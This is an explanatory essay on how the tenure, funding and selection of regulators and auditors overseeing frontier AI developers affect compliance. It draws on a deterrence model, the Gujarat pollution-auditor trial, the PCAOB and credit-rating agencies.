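# Independence, tenure and funding of the bodies that oversee AI developers

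## What makes an overseer of AI developers independent

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make safety commitments about testing, safeguards, reporting or pausing. Some of these commitments are voluntary and some are legal duties. A developer usually sets them out in a safety framework, which names the risks it tests for and the steps it will take at each level of risk. Governments and the companies themselves are setting up outside bodies to check whether developers keep these commitments. The bodies differ in who can dismiss their heads, who pays for them and who chooses them. How much those differences change what developers do is an open question.

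Suppose a developer promises to test every new model before release for the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. (*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), proposed a similar minimum, in which developers assess the risk first, let the result decide whether and how to release the model, and bring in outside experts.) The developer hires a testing firm, and three weeks before launch the firm finds a score above the level. The developer chose this firm, pays it, and will soon decide whether to hire it again. A government inspector in the firm's place would have no contract to lose, but a minister who wants the launch to go ahead might be able to dismiss the inspector or cut the inspector's staff.

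A developer complies with a commitment by doing what it committed to do. In this case, it complies only if it holds the model back, whatever its published report contains.

Four kinds of body might oversee AI developers. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers to demand information and to punish. A testing institute is a state-funded technical body that evaluates models but has no power to punish. A private auditor examines a developer under contract, and is called an independent verification organization (IVO) if a government has designated it as qualified to assess AI systems or developers. A self-regulatory organization is funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor.

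Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough without a public authority that can identify and punish breaches. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* reaches a similar view more reluctantly. It supports giving officials wide discretion only where no other kind of regulation can do the job and the goal outweighs the danger of that discretion, and it concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions.

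### Tenure, money and selection

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) treats independence as a matter of degree. An independent body forms its own view of what to do and can act on it without outside restriction. It must be able to do both despite pressure from politicians and the companies it regulates. Formal independence is the protections that a law or charter gives the body, covering terms of office, grounds for removal, budget and powers. Actual independence is how far the body in practice decides against the wishes of the government or the industry.

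Tenure covers how long the head of a body holds the post and what can end it early. Removal protection allows dismissal before the end of a term only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scores regulators' independence partly on these terms. On dismissal, a regulator scores 1 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no specific provision, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss at will. Terms of more than eight years score 1 and five-year terms score 0.6. Tenure protects the head against whoever has the power to dismiss them. For a regulator or a testing institute, that is the government, so tenure protects against industry pressure only when it comes through ministers. It does not prevent an official from being influenced by the hope of a later job.

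Protected funding is money that neither the government of the day nor the overseen companies can withhold in response to an overseer's decision. A levy, meaning a compulsory charge on those companies set by rule and not by negotiation, can meet that definition. An annual grant usually cannot, and neither can a fee that the companies renegotiate every few years. Gilardi's index is a poor guide to whether funding is protected, because it was designed to measure only independence from elected politicians. It gives a regulator funded by industry fees the full score of 1 for its source of money and one funded by the government 0, but anyone worried about the industry's influence might want those scores reversed.

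The weakest way to select an overseer is issuer-pays, in which the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. If someone else assigns the auditor, the developer loses its most direct influence over the result. For public bodies, the danger is that one minister chooses the head alone. Having parliament and government choose jointly reduces that danger.

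Gilardi and Maggetti compared how independent 16 European regulators were from politicians on paper and in practice, and found a weak positive link that was not statistically significant. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and the Swedish financial regulator less. The estimated slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so a range of two standard errors either side runs from about −0.5 to 1.2. The sample is too small to show whether formal protections are useless or very effective.

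Independence can also grow without much formal support. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, judged that the scientific committees of the European medicines agency had become more independent during the 1990s because their members wanted an international reputation for good science. Those members represented national regulators and served renewable three-year terms, an arrangement that would seem to encourage obedience. Majone's conclusion is an observer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that professional standing is a fourth source of protection, which a statute cannot simply grant.

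### Why governments insulate officials, and why they might not

An overseer is captured when money, careers, information or a shared outlook lead it to serve the interests of those it oversees. The classic source on capture is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. It usually prefers limits on entry to cash subsidies, because new entrants would share any subsidy. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voters cannot hold a ballot on every tariff and licence. They elect representatives with wide discretion, whom a small group with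 a lot at stake can influence.

Stigler's main test examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

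Stigler's evidence is suggestive, but it shows railways, farmers and road users pressing for different rules, which falls short of showing that one industry controls its regulator. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and cites the "as a rule" sentence as an example. For AI, the more useful point is that Stigler's industries get their way in the legislature, before any official takes up a post. Tenure cannot repair a law that favours the companies from the start. Licensing frontier developers, an option that Anderljung and colleagues considered, is also the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler expected established companies to want.

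A second theory is that independent bodies make governments' promises more credible. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argued that this credible commitment is the main reason to hand powers to them. Elected politicians hold office for a limited time and cannot bind their successors, so anyone affected by a policy has to consider that it may be reversed. Gilardi retells a standard illustration from the economists Kydland and Prescott. A government announces that it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People who doubt the announcement build there anyway, and once the houses stand, the government prefers to protect them. Delegation solves this problem only if the new decision-maker is not prone to the same change of mind. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, adds that the government must also have no opportunity to influence the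 decisions, which is the argument for secure tenure.

The theory was developed for utilities, where the fear is that a government will squeeze companies once they have sunk money into pipes and cables. With AI safety, a government is instead tempted to relax the strict rules it has announced when a launch, an investment or a national lead is at stake. Majone also describes a case of this kind, in which the first head of the British rivers authority resigned, allegedly because a minister pressed him to go easy on a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

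Governments seem less willing to give independence to regulators that protect people from harm than to those that oversee utilities. In a study of 106 regulators in 17 countries, Gilardi found that those for telecommunications and electricity were about twice as independent on paper as those for medicines, food safety and the environment. He argues that investors stay away from governments that lack credibility, whereas consumers who need protection put less pressure on governments. AI safety looks more like medicines and food safety than like telecommunications and electricity.

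Critics of this independence object that insulated officials answer to no voter. Majone quotes the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who in 1955 saw in independent commissions "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". The U.S. Supreme Court gave the objection legal force in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Texas Standard quotes the majority as saying that only the power of removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

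Majone argued that independent officials can account for themselves by publishing reasons, holding hearings, reporting to the legislature and defending their decisions in court. He also observed that European regulators of the time were both less independent and less accountable than American ones, so a country need not trade independence for accountability. His argument is good, but the procedures take time. Stigler cited an estimate that federal review, including its delays, added 5 to 6 per cent to the price of natural gas. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the European Union's independent institutions, also casts doubt on the premise that insulated bodies see further ahead, at least during volatility and government by emergency, conditions that may well apply to AI policy.

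### A model of the developer's choice

None of these theories connects an overseer's independence to a company's conduct. For that the economics of crime is more help. In Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, the state has two separate levers, the probability that it discovers and convicts an offender and the size of the punishment. A person offends if the expected gain exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker rolled discovery and conviction into a single probability. For AI developers it helps to split that probability into three:

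expected penalty = chance that someone finds the breach × chance that the finder reports it truthfully × chance that someone enforces the rule × size of the penalty

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. The developer complies when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of complying, which includes delay, lost sales and the price of the tests.

In an example with invented numbers, holding back a model would cost a developer 40 million dollars, and the penalty for a breach is 500 million. An auditor has a 50 per cent chance of finding the breach, and the authorities have a 50 per cent chance of acting on a truthful report. The two rows differ only in the chance that the auditor reports truthfully.

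| Chance of truthful reporting | Expected penalty | Cost of complying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 500 = 112.5 million | 40 million | complies |
| 20% | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 25 million | 40 million | breaches |

The developer stops complying when the chance that the auditor reports truthfully falls below 32 per cent. A legislature would have to raise the penalty from 500 million to more than 800 million dollars to restore compliance under the less honest auditor.

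The choice of auditor affects how truthfully breaches are reported. Budget mostly affects the chance of finding a breach, since it pays for testers and computing time. Tenure mostly affects enforcement, since a head who cannot lose the post over a decision is freer to make it. A threatened budget cut can also discourage enforcement, and in a testing institute, which enforces nothing, secure tenure would lead to franker reports. Deterrence depends on these three factors multiplied together, so protecting one achieves little where another is near zero. For example, a perfectly honest institute deters nobody unless a regulator, a customer or the public penalizes the developer for what the institute finds.

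One argument against insulation is that tenure protects lenient officials as well as strict ones. Gilardi found that, up to a point, governments tend to grant more independence where they risk losing office to rivals with different preferences. One reason to do so is to bind those rivals. A government friendly to developers could therefore appoint a friendly head whom a stricter successor could not remove, making enforcement less likely. Protection from removal also leaves politicians other ways to weaken an overseer. According to *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher et al., 2022), politicians who have tried to curb independent bodies have often preferred existing controls and non-compliance to taking powers back.

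The model assumes that an overseer never penalises a developer that has kept its commitment. If an overseer might do so, deterrence depends on the difference between the expected penalty for breaching and the expected penalty for complying, so an auditor who condemns every developer gives them no reason to comply. The model also counts only money, whereas Becker's offenders weigh utility, so a developer that dreads a scandal may comply at a lower expected penalty than the model implies.

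### Why the evidence comes from older fields

A supervisory authority for frontier developers was still a proposal when Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, so any regime that has started since then is younger than a single five-year term. Testing removal protection also requires an overseer to decide against a government or company that could retaliate, and someone to compare the outcome with that of a similar body without the protection. Truthful reporting is even harder to observe, because checking it requires a second, trustworthy measurement of what the auditor was supposed to find. With frontier models, even the first measurement is unreliable, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected.

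Older fields have had decades to produce such conflicts and comparisons, though researchers have been slow to use them. In 2005, Gilardi asked whether independent agencies make any difference to regulation and answered that nobody knew. *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) found that political scientists had still mostly explained why governments create independent agencies and had paid less attention to what the agencies achieve. Cases where someone measured how the companies themselves behaved are even rarer, and they matter most for AI.

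## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

One of those rare measurements comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The researchers changed how some factories got their auditors, then measured whether the auditors reported truthfully and whether the factories polluted less.

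### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the board.

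The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Gujarat therefore already had compulsory rotation and a penalty for false reporting when the trial began.

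Many auditors charged so little that they seemed not to be taking measurements at all. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average (about 480 dollars), and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme because the board ignored the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the reports.

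### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a four-part reform of the audit system for 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 as a control group.

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor by lot and the plant had to accept the result, so it could not shop around for leniency.
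- Central payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a pool that the researchers had raised, whatever the report contained. The fee covered the average cost of the work plus a small margin.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
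- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the researchers took the gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaged the results into one score. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

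Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants to measure their true pollution. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey took 2,953 pollution samples from 408 plants across both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The distortion is clearest in the figures for suspended particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, including 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors seem to have reported readings just low enough for plants to comply.

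The next table covers all the pollutants. The shares for the reformed system follow from the article's regression estimates.

| System | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. For particulates, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 per cent of plants as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

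In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the change.

### What the plants did

Pollution at plants in the reformed system fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. Most of the fall was in water pollutants, and the estimate for air was small and statistically insignificant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the team belongs to, describes the result as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the strength of the evidence on air. The average also depends on a few very dirty control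 plants. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine.

Compliance, the share of readings within the legal limit, rose by only 2.7 percentage points from a base of 57 per cent. The standard error was also 2.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 8 points. Almost all of the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of plants, many of which presumably stayed above the limit.

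The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. It took one of these steps in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over. As the model of the developer's choice would predict, the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were likely to face a heavy penalty if an auditor reported truthfully.

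Around 30 per cent of plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though the penalty could be closure, and the reform did not significantly change that share. Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants in the control group were among those that did not file.

### How much of this was payment?

The 80 per cent figure is the effect of the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the trial cannot show what effect the central pool would have had on its own.

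Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency keep winning business. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. The fee increase alone also gave the average auditor no reason to be honest, because it added about 21,000 rupees per audit, while taking real measurements added about 26,000 in costs.

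There is some evidence on the separate parts of the reform, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at control plants, apparently because they realised that their work there might be checked too. Both findings suggest that checking, and rewards tied to checking, accounted for a good part of the reform's effect.

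Two studies of credit rating agencies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the influence of the client. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings diverged more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that who pays affects the ratings, but the two agencies could differ in many other ways. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Distance from the client therefore seems to matter even when the same employer pays both teams.

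### More inspectors, chosen at random

If private auditors are unreliable, a government could send more of its own inspectors instead. The same team tested this in Gujarat alongside the audit trial by doubling the rate of state inspections at a random group of plants and having the board assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance increased only slightly.

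In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the control group to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the board was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, which received most of its costly penalties.

When the board's officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted in this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less secure than the experimental result. The researchers also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce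 emissions, which is a reason to want honest auditors as well as inspectors.

Assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from influencing who audited them, but choosing plants to inspect at random hurt because it ignored what officials knew about where to look. Extra staff at an overseer of AI developers will therefore achieve little if they spend their time routinely checking low-risk models, or if the breaches they find carry no real penalty. The case for official discretion assumes, however, that officials want to find breaches. A captured regulator could use the same discretion to avoid the worst offenders.

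### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The audit scheme was based on a court order, so the changes also needed the High Court's consent, and they took effect only in 2015. Since then, the board's software has picked the auditors. Plants still pay them, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

As of 2019, the board had not introduced the back-checks, in which academics would repeat the auditors' measurements on site. 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions, and 3ie thought that shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain why the board left the back-checks out. The board did adopt random assignment, and Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB)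 Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that it planned to allot auditors by lot for 2020–21.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) reviewed the scheme in a 2022 report on air pollution in the state. The report's chapter *Other important issues* covers audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. The auditors' figures for air pollution did not match the board's inspections or the continuous monitors that some plants had installed, which shows that the audits needed checking. But the CAG gave neither the size nor the direction of the mismatch and made no comparison with the years before the reform, so its review cannot show whether auditors had gone back to understating their clients' pollution. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of plants the board supervised had more than tripled in about a decade.

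Other states were slower. Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) ordered that it would choose auditors at random for some plants and pay them itself. This went further than Gujarat, but 3ie found no change in practice two years later. India's national rules on environmental audits, adopted in August 2025, include random selection. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, objects that a government official's findings override the auditor's when the two conflict and that nobody has to publish the audits. Officials could use the override to correct dishonest audits, but a compliant official could also use it to overrule an honest auditor.

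### Which conditions hold for AI audits

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same thing by the same method and expect a similar result. In one respect, AI models are better suited to back-checks than chimneys are, because a stored copy of a model stays the same between tests, while emissions vary from day to day. But there is no standard way to measure dangerous capabilities, and two competent teams may get different results from the same model. A gap between the auditor's and the back-checker's results would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat.

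Public authorities set numerical pollution limits in Gujarat. A frontier developer usually sets its own thresholds in its safety framework, often in ambiguous terms, and can revise them. An honest auditor can therefore report accurately that a developer has met its standard even if the developer has just lowered it.

Enforcement is a larger gap. In the year before the trial, the board cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants in the sample, so plants had good reason to care what auditors reported. Independent AI auditors would need the backing of a regulator with the authority to stop a release and a record of using it. The Gujarat results suggest that without such a regulator, or some other serious consequence for developers, auditors would report more truthfully but developers would change little about their conduct.

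Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of interchangeable audit firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and few outside teams can test their models, so there would be few evaluators to assign at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work, as it probably would with AI developers. The United States created an overseer for company auditors in 2002 but left companies to hire their own auditors. Some proposals for AI would pay evaluators from a pooled fund. This would copy the part of the Gujarat trial that is easiest to set up, but the fund's designers would still have to decide who picks the evaluators and who repeats a sample of their tests.

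## Company auditors and credit raters in the United States

The United States reformed company auditing in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, and of Arthur Andersen, its auditor.

### Enron and the law of 2002

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. A month later Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its in-house accounting specialists, off Enron matters after Enron's managers complained about him. Bass had objected to how Enron accounted for the partnerships it used to keep losses and debts off its books. That November Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.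 Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing long before then.

The effect of the consulting is hard to judge, since an audit fee of 25 million dollars is itself a good reason not to upset a client. Congress acted on both kinds of fee in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, though much more firmly on consulting. Auditors may no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, systems design, internal auditing and several other services. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, although the firm can keep the client indefinitely. A committee of directors who are independent of the company's management now hires the auditor and sets the fee. This puts some distance between the auditor and the managers who prepare the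 accounts, but the committee is still part of the company, which pays the auditor.

The Act's other large change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. In 2011 the board raised the idea of making companies change audit firms every few years. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid this, and the board dropped the idea.

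### How the PCAOB works

Before 2002, the US audit profession regulated itself. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, describe a peer review system in which audit firms examined one another every three years. The profession paid for the reviews, which mostly covered a firm's general procedures and seldom led to penalties.

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the federal regulator of the stock markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints its five members for staggered five-year terms. The SEC must also approve the board's rules and annual budget. Most of the money comes from a compulsory support fee, which the audit firms' clients (listed companies and broker-dealers) pay rather than the firms themselves. A client cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes an inspection. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw's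 *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget*, from December 2024, put the budget at about $399 million, for overseeing the auditors of more than 6,500 companies and 3,300 broker-dealers.

The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Its inspectors, many of them former auditors, choose some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, an inspection does not repeat the original work, so a finding of too little evidence does not show that the client's accounts are wrong.

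The firm can respond before the board publishes its report. The report does not name the clients whose audits the inspectors examined. Criticisms of a firm's overall quality control stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. All of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) received such criticisms in the first round of inspections, but they satisfied the board in time, so none of the criticisms became public. This rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors do not learn what the problems were.

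Inspecting one firm's audits can lead to corrections by other firms' clients. In a 2004 case, inspectors found that five of Deloitte's clients had misclassified certain debts. Deloitte searched its other audits and found three more clients with the same error, and the board alerted other audit firms, whose clients then corrected their accounts too. Gipper and colleagues counted 84 corrections of company accounts connected with findings in inspection reports from 2003 to 2005, though inspections did not cause all of them.

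### Whether inspections improved audits

Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted audited accounts more after inspections began. If they did, share prices should have reacted more strongly to announcements of unexpectedly high or low profits. The study compared 4,289 companies whose auditors came under inspection with 579 foreign companies also listed in the United States. The foreign companies were subject to most of the Act's other rules, but the board did not yet inspect their auditors.

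The price reaction to a given surprise grew significantly in the inspected group relative to the foreign one. On some simplifying assumptions, the increase was worth as much to a company as a fall in its cost of capital from 10 per cent to 9.27 per cent. The effect was weak after the board's first, limited inspections and stronger after full inspections began, as one would expect if inspections were the cause. It also appeared among clients of small audit firms, where the researchers could compare audit firms already inspected with those not yet inspected. Two of the three researchers had ties to the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an adviser. The study measures investors' confidence, which could rise even if audits did not improve.

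Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Some governments did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors had clients listed in the United States. Auditors who were open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before inspections began, and the gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first inspection also improved foreign auditors' work for clients that were not listed in the United States. This suggests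 the auditors changed their general habits, not just the work an inspector might check.

Earlier research had found that inspections had little effect on audits of American companies. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied one part of the audit, the opinion on whether a company's internal checks can catch errors in its accounts. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors gave fewer and fewer adverse opinions and gave clean ones to more companies with misstated accounts. The SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this work more closely.

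DeFond and Lennox followed audit firms over time and found that when inspectors reported a higher deficiency rate at a firm, it went on to give more adverse opinions. Some of these went to companies whose accounts were misstated, so the auditors were not simply being harsher with everyone. Audit fees rose as well. Adverse opinions and higher fees both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor, so inspections seem to have led auditors to act somewhat against their commercial interest.

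All of this evidence concerns inspection. The levy and the SEC's control of the board were in place throughout, so these studies cannot show how much either contributed. They also do not show how much better the audits would be if clients did not choose the auditor. Credit ratings provide better evidence on that last question, because one of the two largest agencies changed who paid it while the other did not.

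### When the borrower pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally bought ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, an issuer can ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous, a practice known as ratings shopping.

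Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each have an even chance of rating a bond one grade too high or one grade too low, and the issuer publishes only the better rating. The published rating is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. It is too high the other three quarters of the time, so the average published rating is half a grade too generous. An agency that notices which ratings win business has a reason to become more lenient.

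*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This cut borrowing costs by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or 51,000 dollars a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

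Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same rise in ratings differently. An issuer that has a contract with an agency may share more private information with it, which could make the higher ratings better informed. Bonsall found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. These agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that investors paid. The default results are hard to explain if the higher ratings were only favours to clients. But better information alone would not obviously raise ratings only where the agency or the issuer had most to gain, so the switch to issuer payment probably gave agencies more information and also inflated ratings somewhat.

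Rating inflation was small in the 1970s but substantial in the years before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. If one agency refused, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A few large banks also brought in much of this business, so losing one of them cost an agency far more than losing an ordinary corporate borrower. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to examine the crisis, reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

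The practice of issuers paying for ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because it was more than thirty years old by then. House prices fell nationwide, which the agencies' models had treated as very unlikely. Moody's employees also told the commission that the agency put more weight on revenue and market share after it went public in 2000.

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the rating agencies' longstanding defence that their business depends too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any single fee, although several studies have found that the payment model affects ratings. Andersen's history also weakens this defence. The firm had worldwide revenue of about 9 billion dollars in 2001, so Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of what it stood to lose, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole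 did. Reputation protects investors only if the people who make a judgement bear the loss when it proves wrong, and errors in rating mortgage securities could take years to emerge.

Charging investors for ratings creates a different conflict, because investors who already own a bond prefer a high rating. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants let their clients' positions influence their ratings, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Assigning agencies at random would avoid both conflicts. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to mortgage securities and similar products. In the final law, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

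### Who controls the board

The levy stops audit firms and their clients from cutting off the PCAOB's funding. At first the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protected the board's members from the SEC, which could remove a member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing the office, or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. The SEC could therefore dismiss a member for enforcing too little but not for enforcing too much.

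That protection ended after a lawsuit by Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada audit firm that had received a critical inspection report, and the Free Enterprise Fund, a free-market campaign group. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It held by five votes to four that also protecting the board members beneath them left the president too little control. The court struck out the board members' protection and kept the rest of the Act, so the SEC could dismiss them at will. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the SEC already had almost complete control over what the board did. *Trump v. Slaughter* took the majority's reasoning further in 2026.

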